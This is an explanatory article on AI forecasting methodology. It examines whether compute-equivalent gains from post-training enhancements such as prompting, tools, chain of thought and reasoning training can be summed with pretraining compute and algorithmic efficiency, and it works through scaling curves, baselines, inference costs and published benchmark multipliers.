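# Can post-training gains be added to pretraining effective compute?

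## Training compute, effective compute and post-training gains

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Many forecasts of AI progress rely on it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers also improve models by finding better training methods and, after the main training run, by teaching a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length before it answers. To put everything on one scale, forecasters convert these improvements into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, and add it all up. Every conversion rests on assumptions, and the evidence is weakest for improvements made after the main run.

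### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text in an enormous body of text from what came before. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

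Post-training follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a maths problem. The term "post-training enhancement" is broader and covers anything done after pretraining that raises performance. It includes changes that don't alter the model's parameters, such as a better-worded prompt, access to a web browser, or scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, remember and act.

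Inference means running the finished model, and inference compute is the computation each run takes. Reasoning models need a lot of it because they write out long intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model runs. Some post-training enhancements work largely by using more inference compute for each answer.

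### Why more training compute helps

The standard measure of success in pretraining is prediction error, or loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 2 for the first model and 4 for the second, as if they were choosing among two or four equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one process creates.

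More compute allows a developer to train a larger model on more text. A larger model can represent more patterns, and more text contains more examples of the rare ones. The loss then falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the unpredictability of text that no model can remove, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same proportion. If α were 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would cut it by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. That regularity lets developers predict the result of a large run from several small ones. It also means that equal steps of progress take ever larger absolute amounts of compute, which is the reason for counting compute in factors.

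Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually rise as well, because predicting a chemistry text well requires learning some chemistry. They rise less smoothly, because no score can pass 100% and some skills appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step.

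Another limitation of loss is that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses OpenAI's figures to compare GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and finds little difference in pretraining. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, he attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. He adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces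 during that time, which may distort the comparison. Pretraining progress has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from the same data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forecast that left out either pretraining or post-training would therefore have missed much of the progress.

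### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A factor's size in OOMs is its base-10 logarithm, so 10x is 1 OOM, 100x is 2, and 3x is about 0.48. Adding OOMs is the same as multiplying factors. A 3x improvement followed by a 30x improvement gives 90x, which is 0.48 + 1.48, or about 2 OOMs. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold (0.7 OOMs) a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the biggest runs now likely exceed 10^26 FLOP.

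Suppose that researchers discover a training method that needs only a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance as the old one. A developer with a budget of 10^25 FLOP can now train a model that would previously have taken 10^26. The physical budget is the same, but it acts like one ten times larger. Effective compute is the name for that larger figure:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

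Here algorithmic efficiency is 10, and effective compute is 10^26 FLOP relative to the old method. An effective compute figure has no meaning unless the older method is specified. Because effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, their logarithms add, so 25 OOMs of physical operations plus 1 OOM of efficiency make 26 OOMs of effective compute.

OpenAI observed in an early analysis that a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, and that such gains speed up research somewhat as extra compute would. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure these gains, as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability or as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. Effective compute uses the first measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates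 that if efficiency improves 3x a year, a frequently cited estimate, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word here, because it also covers better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that combined model designs and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved compute efficiency by 12.0x and better model designs improved it by 3.7x, or about 1.1 and 0.6 OOMs. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about ten million times less than today's largest, and they suspect that data quality matters less for larger models.

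In a 2026 newsletter essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains effective compute with a graph of capability against training compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The old training method gives a rising line, and a better method shifts that line to the left by the size of the efficiency gain. A single number describes the gain only if the two lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain might be 3x for a small model and 30x for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) says that many forecasts assume equal gains at every level of compute. It also finds that when gains vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline chosen for the comparison. Effective compute is therefore a useful simplification even before post-training gains are added.

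### The compute-equivalent gain

Post-training enhancements are harder to place on this scale, because they often affect quite different tasks. It is unclear how ten extra points on a maths test compare with ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common currency. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), takes four steps:

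1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach the score from step 2.
4. Divide: the CEG is C′/C.

C and C′ should each be the least compute needed to reach the corresponding score, because a wastefully trained model would distort the ratio.

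In an invented example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a chemistry test, or 50% with a few solved problems in its prompt. Without the solved problems, larger models in the same family reach 50% only at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the CEG is 5, or 0.7 OOMs. Step 3 requires knowing how the unenhanced score rises with training compute, a relationship called the reference curve. Where this curve is nearly flat, a modest improvement in score gives a huge CEG. If no unenhanced model of any size could do the task, there is no meaningful CEG.

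Davidson and colleagues sorted post-training enhancements into five types, which sometimes overlap.

| Type | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the model can use | Giving it a calculator for arithmetic |
| Prompting | The text that goes into the model | Showing it two solved problems before asking a third |
| Scaffolding | The program that organises its work | Splitting a research task among several copies of the model |
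| Solution choice | How a final answer is picked | Generating fifty answers and submitting the most common |
| Data | The material for fine-tuning | Training further on maths papers with their equations intact |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5 on the relevant benchmarks, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Some techniques did not increase inference compute, while others increased it about a hundredfold.

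The survey dates from December 2023, before reasoning models, and its description of post-training as needing almost no compute is out of date. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a joint piece with writers from Google DeepMind, puts pretraining at 90–99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Reasoning training and other newer methods can now use significant compute. The operations used for reinforcement learning are part of training compute, so a forecaster who includes them in the hardware total and then adds the whole improvement from reinforcement learning counts part of that improvement twice.

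### The fifth order of magnitude

A forecast for the next few years might include 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from bigger training runs, 2 from better algorithms and 1 from post-training, for a total of 5 OOMs, or a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. Is the post-training OOM the same kind of quantity as the other four?

The hardware OOMs mean that the developer performs a hundred times as many operations. The algorithmic OOMs involve no extra operations. They mean that a model trained with the new method should predict the same text as well as a model trained with the old method and a hundred times the compute, which is fairly easy to test. The post-training OOM usually has a narrower meaning: on certain benchmarks, the enhanced model scored like an unenhanced one with ten times the training compute. Pretraining loss cannot confirm this, since the base model may be unchanged. Davidson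 and colleagues warn that an enhancement with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic but not translation, whereas a bigger training run tends to help with both. The tenfold gain was also measured on a particular model, and it may be larger or smaller on the model in the forecast, which is four OOMs further on. The exact conditions for adding the numbers depend on how the curves with and without the enhancement lie relative to each other.

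Forecasters do make sums of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* counts similar gains as "unhobbling", meaning enhancements that release abilities a base model already has. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), combine yearly growth of 4.5x in training compute, 3x in algorithmic efficiency and 3x in post-training enhancements. The product is about 40x, or 1.6 OOMs, and they conclude that the best models improve as if physical training compute were growing more than 30x a year. Their post-training figure comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, and Ho notes that the company gave no reasoning for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution in a footnote that compute and algorithms complement each other, so their figures describe the effect of modest further increases, and one cannot simply extrapolate from gains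 in only one of them over many OOMs.

Including post-training gains can shorten a forecast by more than a year. If a capability is 5 OOMs of effective compute away, hardware and algorithms together would take 4.4 years to reach it at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates, which add up to about 1.1 OOMs a year. With post-training gains included, it would take 3.1 years. If those gains apply only to mathematics and coding, the shorter estimate might hold for an automated programmer but not for an automated manager.

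Whether post-training gains can be added to effective compute also matters for safety rules. Some rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP, on the assumption that compute roughly indicates what a model can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by 3x to 60x a year, and argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Post-training enhancements make thresholds harder to set, because people who could never afford a frontier training run can apply many of them to an existing model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one that would cause alarm. If a tenfold CEG were equivalent to ten times the compute, a regulator could size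 that buffer in FLOP and lower the threshold by one OOM. But if the gain is confined to a few tasks, one OOM could be far too much for most uses of a model and too little for the chemistry or hacking skill that prompted the rule.

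## Theory: the conditions under which multipliers can be added

Compute-equivalent gains add up exactly on a single task with a single reference curve, as long as each gain is measured from the score the previous one reached. Suppose that unenhanced models gain 10 points on a coding test for every order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, and that one trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 20. Fine-tuning it on code raises its score to 30, and letting it run and correct its own programs then raises its score to 35. Unenhanced models reach 30 points at 10^25 FLOP and 35 at 10^25.5, so fine-tuning was worth 1 OOM, running and correcting programs was worth 0.5, and both changes together were worth 1.5.

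This holds for any set of scores. Let E(s) be the training compute at which an unenhanced model reaches score s. If a system moves from score s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂, the steps are worth

[log E(s₁) − log E(s₀)] + [log E(s₂) − log E(s₁)] = log E(s₂) − log E(s₀)

The middle score cancels out, as do all the intermediate scores when there are more steps. This holds for any reference curve that keeps rising. A larger training run is also a move along the curve, so its gain can be added to the gain from a better prompt.

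However, the sum only describes changes that have already happened. If the developer had let the model run programs first, the score might have risen from 20 to 28, and fine-tuning might then have raised it to 35. The total would still be 1.5 OOMs, but running programs would account for 0.8 of them instead of 0.5. A forecaster takes a multiplier from one task, model size and combination of techniques, and applies it to others. For that to work, the multiplier must be the same on every task that matters, at every level of training compute, and whatever other enhancements developers combine it with. All the multipliers in the sum must share a baseline, and the gains should have similar kinds of cost.

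### The same multiplier on every task

The size of a multiplier depends on the reference curve as much as on the enhancement. In Example A, an enhancement raises a model's score by 20 points on each of two tests. On a general knowledge quiz, unenhanced models gain 20 points per OOM of training compute, so the enhancement is worth 1 OOM. On a planning puzzle, they gain only 5 points per OOM, so the same 20 points are worth 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may be tempted to choose tests that make their technique look good, so the highest published compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) may come from shallow reference curves.

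If one underlying ability determined the scores on both tests, the enhancement would have the same multiplier on each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple model of this kind. Each AI model has a single capability number, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(θ − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when θ = D. Capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

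θ = k·ln C + a

Here k is the rate at which compute improves capability, and a is the quality of the training method. Suppose that an enhancement raises θ by Δ. An unenhanced model reaches the same θ with compute C′ when k·ln(C′/C) = Δ, so

CEG = C′/C = exp(Δ/k)

Neither α nor D appears in the result, so the multiplier is the same on every benchmark. The gains in percentage points can still differ. With the paper's average k of 0.168, an enhancement worth 1 OOM raises θ by about 0.39. A model that started at 50% on two benchmarks would rise to 82% on one with α = 4 and to 60% on one with α = 1. Ten times the training compute would have produced the same two scores.

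In Example A, an enhancement that acted like 1 OOM of compute would have added 20 points on the quiz and 5 on the puzzle. The actual enhancement added 20 on both, so it must have done something that extra compute does not do. Unequal multipliers are therefore evidence against a single currency, but not proof, because noisy scores, badly trained reference models or a test close to its ceiling can also make multipliers differ. Some gaps are wide, though. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one method of fine-tuning on scientific papers had a multiplier below 9 on two benchmarks and above 67 on two others.

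There is good evidence that benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. Researchers test this by looking for a general factor, a single weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for most of the differences between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. But according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models in 2023 and found three separate abilities, which were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the most closely linked to model size, which suggests that scale may not improve all three equally.

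The general factor may also be getting weaker. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes Krakauer's analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. One component accounted for as much as 92% of the variation through early 2024, but its share fell to about 64% as developers released models specialised for reasoning, which depend most on post-training.

Even a strong general factor would leave the question open. Released models differ in size, data, age and post-training at the same time, so a newer model tends to be better at everything. An enhancement changes only one thing about one model, so it may not improve performance on every task. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but a vocabulary course doesn't increase shoe size. The direct test is to measure the enhancement's multiplier on several different tasks.

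A forecaster needs equal multipliers only on the tasks that bear on the forecast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. A gain in coding alone might improve only the narrow capabilities.

### Curves that are not parallel

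A multiplier can be the same on every task and still change with the amount of training compute. In Example B, the unenhanced score is 10 × (log₁₀ C − 22) and the enhanced score is 15 × (log₁₀ C − 22). Both scores are zero at 10^22 FLOP, but the enhanced score rises faster as compute increases.

At 10^24 FLOP, the unenhanced model scores 20 and the enhanced model scores 30. Unenhanced models reach 30 at 10^25 FLOP, so matching the enhanced model takes 10 times more compute. If the developer would rather save money and keep the score at 20, the enhanced method needs about 10^23.33 FLOP, which reduces compute by a factor of only 4.6.

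| Training compute (FLOP) | Unenhanced score | Enhanced score | Extra compute needed to match the enhanced model | Compute saved at the unenhanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10 | 15 | 3.2x | 2.2x |
| 10^24 | 20 | 30 | 10x | 4.6x |
| 10^25 | 30 | 45 | 32x | 10x |
| 10^26 | 40 | 60 | 100x | 22x |

Davidson and colleagues define CEG as the extra compute needed, but consider the compute saved an equally valid definition. The two definitions agree when the curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, because the horizontal distance between the curves is then the same at every score. In Example B, the curves are not parallel, and the distance is 0.67 OOMs at a score of 20 and 1 OOM at a score of 30. A multiplier is therefore incomplete without the score or the amount of compute at which it was measured.

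The error in a forecast can be large. Suppose a forecaster measures the tenfold gain at 10^24 FLOP and expects training compute to grow a hundredfold. Adding 1 OOM to 2 gives 3 OOMs, so the forecast is a score of 50, the same as an unenhanced model trained with 10^27 FLOP. But the enhanced model scores 60 at 10^26 FLOP, which is 4 OOMs above the starting point, so the forecast is 1 OOM too low. If the enhancement became less useful as models grew, the forecast would be too high. For example, a calculator helps little when a model already multiplies large numbers reliably.

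Several post-training techniques seem to help larger models more. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting usually brings bigger gains in larger models, and that small versions of Toolformer, a model trained to call tools such as a calculator, had trouble learning to use them. Anson Ho suggests in an essay for Epoch AI that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. He also cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve.

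### The multiplier as a function of compute

The way to deal with scale dependence is to replace the single number with a function. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines a CEG function f(C) for an old and a new training method. The old method with compute C and the new method with compute C/f(C) reach the same performance. A CEG multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen level of compute, f(C₀). This version measures compute saved. In Example B it is

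f(C) = (C/10^22)^(1/3)

which gives 4.6 at 10^24 FLOP, 10 at 10^25 and about 22 at 10^26.

The scaling law for prediction error shows where such a function might come from. Suppose that the old method follows L = L₀ + A·C^(−α) and the new one follows L = L₀ + A′·C^(−α′). Setting the losses equal and solving for the compute saved gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the new method changes only A, the exponents are equal, so C cancels and the multiplier is constant. If it also raises α from 0.05 to 0.06, the multiplier grows by about 47% with every additional order of magnitude of compute.

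The function also gives an exact rule for combining successive improvements. Suppose that method 2 replaces method 1, and method 3 then replaces method 2. Method 1 with compute C matches method 2 with C/f₁₂(C), so the next gain has to be read at that smaller amount:

f₁₃(C) = f₁₂(C) × f₂₃(C/f₁₂(C))

If both replacements had the function from Example B, the first would cut the compute needed from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 10. At 10^24 FLOP the second would save a factor of 4.6, so the total saving would be a factor of 46. Multiplying the two savings at 10^25 FLOP, both a factor of 10, would overstate the total as 100. Multiplying savings measured at the same compute C gives the right total when f₂₃ is constant between C/f₁₂(C) and C.

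The function is undefined at scores that the old method can never reach. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the larger language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, a saving of more than 30x, or about 1.5 OOMs. But Ho points out that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to get a more capable model from the same 10^25. The saving applies only below the frontier, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of what the best models will do. Most estimates also leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

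### Interaction and shared baselines

Enhancements overlap when they correct the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 maths questions correctly and that unenhanced models gain 10 points per OOM. A calculator would correct 10 of its wrong answers. Generating many answers and choosing the most common would also correct 10, including 6 that the calculator corrects. Each technique is worth 1 OOM by itself. Together they correct 14 answers and are worth 1.4 OOMs, so the interaction is −0.6 OOMs.

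Davidson and colleagues suspect that such diminishing returns are common among enhancements for the same task, but they had too little data to test this. If gains always multiplied, five techniques with a CEG of 10 each would together equal a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

Interaction can also go the other way. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A is given by

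1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process takes half the compute. Making one ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, a gain of only 1.8x. Improving both tenfold gives a gain of 10x, about three times what a forecaster would predict by testing each improvement alone and multiplying the gains.

A component's measured gain also depends on whether researchers add it to a plain model or remove it from a finished system. Researchers often do the latter, which is called an ablation, and measure how much worse the system gets. In the maths example, adding the calculator to the plain model is worth 1 OOM. Removing it from the full system loses only 4 correct answers, or 0.4 OOM, because choosing the most common answer still corrects the other 6.

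Ablations can also exaggerate gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares them to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might work worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would overstate how much engines have improved. The paper suggests this may explain why its separate gains multiplied to 21.7x but the combined gain was 7.9x.

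Even without any interaction, combining multipliers from different baselines can count the same improvement twice. Suppose that reasoning training has a CEG of 10 and chain-of-thought prompting has a CEG of 5, both relative to a plain base model. Reasoning training teaches the model to write out intermediate steps without a special prompt, so most of the prompt's benefit is already included in its CEG of 10. To add the prompt's contribution, a researcher would have to measure it again on the model after reasoning training.

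Double counting can also occur between whole categories of progress. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that all improvements in training software, including post-training, together reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. A forecaster who multiplied that by another 3x for post-training would count post-training twice. With a 3x estimate of progress in pretraining alone, the forecaster could include a separate post-training term without double counting.

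Gains that are added together must also be measured against the same reference method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs, an older type of neural network, grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over a standard transformer, the design that replaced LSTMs, stays at 2x. Adding a post-training multiplier for current models to growth measured against LSTMs may therefore count yearly progress that current models will never show.

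### Gains with a cost at every use

Even if every performance curve met these conditions, a compute-equivalent gain might not be equivalent in cost, because some enhancements need far more inference compute for every answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting increases inference compute by a factor of up to 10. They estimate a factor of about 80 on a coding benchmark for LATS, a program that makes a model explore many possible solutions and learn from its failures. For generating 100 answers to a maths problem and having a second model pick the best one, they estimate a factor of about 200.

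Suppose a developer has a model that was trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP per answer. The developer can get the same improvement from ten times the training compute or from an enhancement that uses 100 times as much compute per answer. The larger training run takes an extra 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and because the larger model has about three times as many parameters, each answer takes about three times as much compute. The enhancement adds no training compute, but each answer takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The enhancement uses less total compute for the first 460 million answers or so, and the larger model uses less after that. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that point in less than a week.

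How much the cost of each answer matters depends on the forecast. A hundredfold increase hardly matters when forecasting whether anyone could use a model to design a dangerous chemical, because the few answers needed would still cost very little compared with training. The increase matters a great deal when forecasting how soon AI will do a large share of office work. It can therefore be right to add the same multiplier in the first forecast but not in the second.

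One response is to estimate an exchange rate between training and inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI research labour as the available inference compute multiplied by an adjustment for the AI model's capability. Their figures imply that ten times the training compute is worth about as much as 9 to 90 times the inference compute. They caution that the estimate is out of date and combines separate studies that used different tasks and generations of models. A more detailed version of their model tracks training and inference separately. Training efficiency multiplies training compute to produce more capable models, while inference efficiency multiplies inference compute to run more of them. This avoids a doubtful conversion, but it leaves a forecast with two totals instead of a single figure for effective compute.

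### Effective compute as a productivity residual

To estimate algorithmic efficiency, researchers often calculate how much of the improvement in AI models they can explain by growth in training compute, and credit the rest to better algorithms, without measuring individual techniques. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity. Economists can't count know-how directly, so they subtract the contribution of extra workers and machines from economic growth and call the remainder the Solow residual.

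Let Q be an index of capability that would grow in proportion to training compute if methods never changed, and let A be algorithmic efficiency. The conventional model is

Q = A × C

so researchers calculate A as Q/C. If capability rises a hundredfold while training compute rises tenfold, algorithmic efficiency must have risen tenfold.

A residual includes everything that the researcher did not measure separately. For AI models, that can include better data, post-training, training aimed at the benchmarks, longer reasoning at inference, and the uncounted compute of a larger model used for distillation. If the capability index comes from the scores of finished models, the residual A already includes post-training gains, and adding them again would count them twice. If the index comes from pretraining loss, A leaves most of those gains out, but converting benchmark scores to training compute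 then has to meet all the earlier conditions.

The equation also assumes that better algorithms and more compute can replace each other at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what could go wrong with an extreme alternative:

Q = min(A, C) × C

Here algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. In arbitrary units, suppose that A is 100 and C is 10, so Q is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because compute is the limit, but raising C to 100 increases Q to 10,000. A researcher who used the conventional equation would see a hundredfold rise in capability from a tenfold rise in compute and conclude that algorithms had become ten times better, even though they had not changed. If the researcher then forecast another tenfold gain from algorithms with no growth in compute, the forecast would be wrong, because capability would not rise.

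Post-training gains might depend partly on the base model. If reasoning training needs a capable base model, improving that training would add little until developers had trained a larger one. Past growth in the multiplier from reasoning training would then partly reflect the growth of base models, and a forecast that counted both in full would count some progress twice.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales as conclusive, but they suggest another possible reason for it. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that got more out of small training runs, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent. Progress might then continue, and multipliers from the years of rapid compute growth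 would be a poor guide to its speed.

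## Multipliers worked out from published benchmark results

Most of the post-training multipliers that forecasters quote come from a December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. They took benchmark scores from other researchers' papers, usually one paper per technique, and estimated how much training compute each model had used, without running any experiments themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023, which leaves little history for projecting a trend.

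Later summaries made the findings sound broader than they were. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), many techniques improved performance on a given benchmark more than using 5x the training compute would have, and some more than using 20x would have. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that 16 methods improved systems' capabilities about as much as 5x the pretraining resources would, and so presents a minimum gain on one benchmark as a typical gain for a whole system.

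### Small enhanced models against large plain ones

Davidson and colleagues' basic method was to find a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much training compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 20, because a plain model would need more than 20 times the compute to match the enhanced model's score. When the enhanced model scored slightly lower than the larger one, they used the ratio of training compute as a rough estimate. When a paper gave scores for at least three sizes of plain model, they could fit a reference curve and read the multiplier from it.

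The table gives some of the results. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Technique | Comparison | CEG | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | 6.7B model beats GPT-3 175B on facts, maths and dates | >20 | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3 6.7B beats GPT-3 175B on SuperGLUE, a language test | >26 | 5–50x |
| Chain of thought | PaLM 62B beats PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | About 9 | Up to 10x |
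| Verification | GPT-3 6B beats a fine-tuned GPT-3 175B on GSM8K | >26 | 200x |
| LATS (agent) | GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on HumanEval, a programming test | >10 | About 80x |

A figure such as ">20" is a lower bound only for that benchmark. When several pairs of models were available for a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair with the highest multiplier, and they reported the tasks they thought most representative. Toolformer's multiplier was above 20 on facts and maths and above 7 on question answering, but it showed no significant gain in translation, even though the model had access to a translation system. Solved examples gave a multiplier of only about 2 on two other benchmarks.

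Other researchers later improved verification by training the second model, which picks the best answer, on human judgements of each step of a solution. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain as 200^(8/20), or about 8x. This second gain is measured from the level that ordinary verification had reached, which is necessary for combining the two gains. But the two figures come from different models and different maths tests, so nobody has observed the total gain that multiplying 26 by 8 gives.

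The LATS result depends on which GPT-4 score it is compared with. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI as a follow-up to the survey, lists four published HumanEval scores for plain GPT-4, ranging from 67% to 87%. It gives GPT-3.5 with LATS a score of 86.9%, but *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) repeated the test five times and reported an average of 80.4%. That average is well above the lowest GPT-4 score and well below the highest, so the CEG of more than 10 could disappear if a higher GPT-4 score were the baseline. OpenAI has also not published the training compute of either model, so the tenfold ratio between them is an outside estimate.

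*AI Agents That Matter* also reports results for LATS with GPT-4 itself. LATS scored 88.0% and cost $134.50 for the whole test, while a much simpler way of using GPT-4 scored 93.2% and cost $2.45. A multiplier measured against a plain model can therefore look large even when a cheaper enhancement would have scored higher.

### Chain of thought, measured again

The multiplier of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting comes from PaLM, a family of Google models. The multiplier was above 67 on one symbolic task, which involved joining letters from a list of words. But Google trained all the PaLM models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. A PaLM 540B trained on more text would have scored higher and been harder for the small model with chain of thought to beat.

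Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a newer family of models. On seven of eight benchmarks, chain of thought gave a multiplier between 1.2x and 2x. On the eighth, an algebra test, the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05x because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. They attribute the lower figures partly to better-trained models and partly to tests with less mathematics. Their main table still gives the older estimate, "> 9 on many benchmarks".

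More recent experiments suggest that the gain from chain of thought depends heavily on the type of task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models with and without it. Chain of thought added 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. It added 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC, two mostly factual multiple-choice tests. On HumanEval, a coding test, it raised one model's score by 23.2 points and lowered another's by 28.7.

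We can use these scores to estimate a rough multiplier for Qwen-2.5-7B by comparing its plain scores with those of the 32B version. If training compute grew in proportion to model size and scores followed a straight line, chain of thought was worth about 470x on GSM8K, 2.4x on MMLU and nothing on ARC. On HumanEval, the larger plain model scored lower than the smaller one, so we have no usable reference curve.

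The maths gains are also large because Kurtulush limited plain answers to 32 or 64 tokens, which left no room for working. Current models usually write out their working unless something stops them. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on GSM8K problems with no such limit. Mathstral, a 7B model specialised in maths, scored 83.8% when given only the problem, and at most 74.2% with worked examples in its prompt, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the problem instead raised Mathstral's score to 86.1%, and raised a general-purpose Llama model's score from 67.3% to 81.4%.

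The original technique therefore has a multiplier below 1 on Mathstral, so a forecast for such models should leave out the 2023 figure. Pushkin and colleagues add that many researchers still test new methods against a baseline that uses worked examples. A new method could appear to gain almost 10 points on Mathstral just by leaving the examples out.

### Minerva

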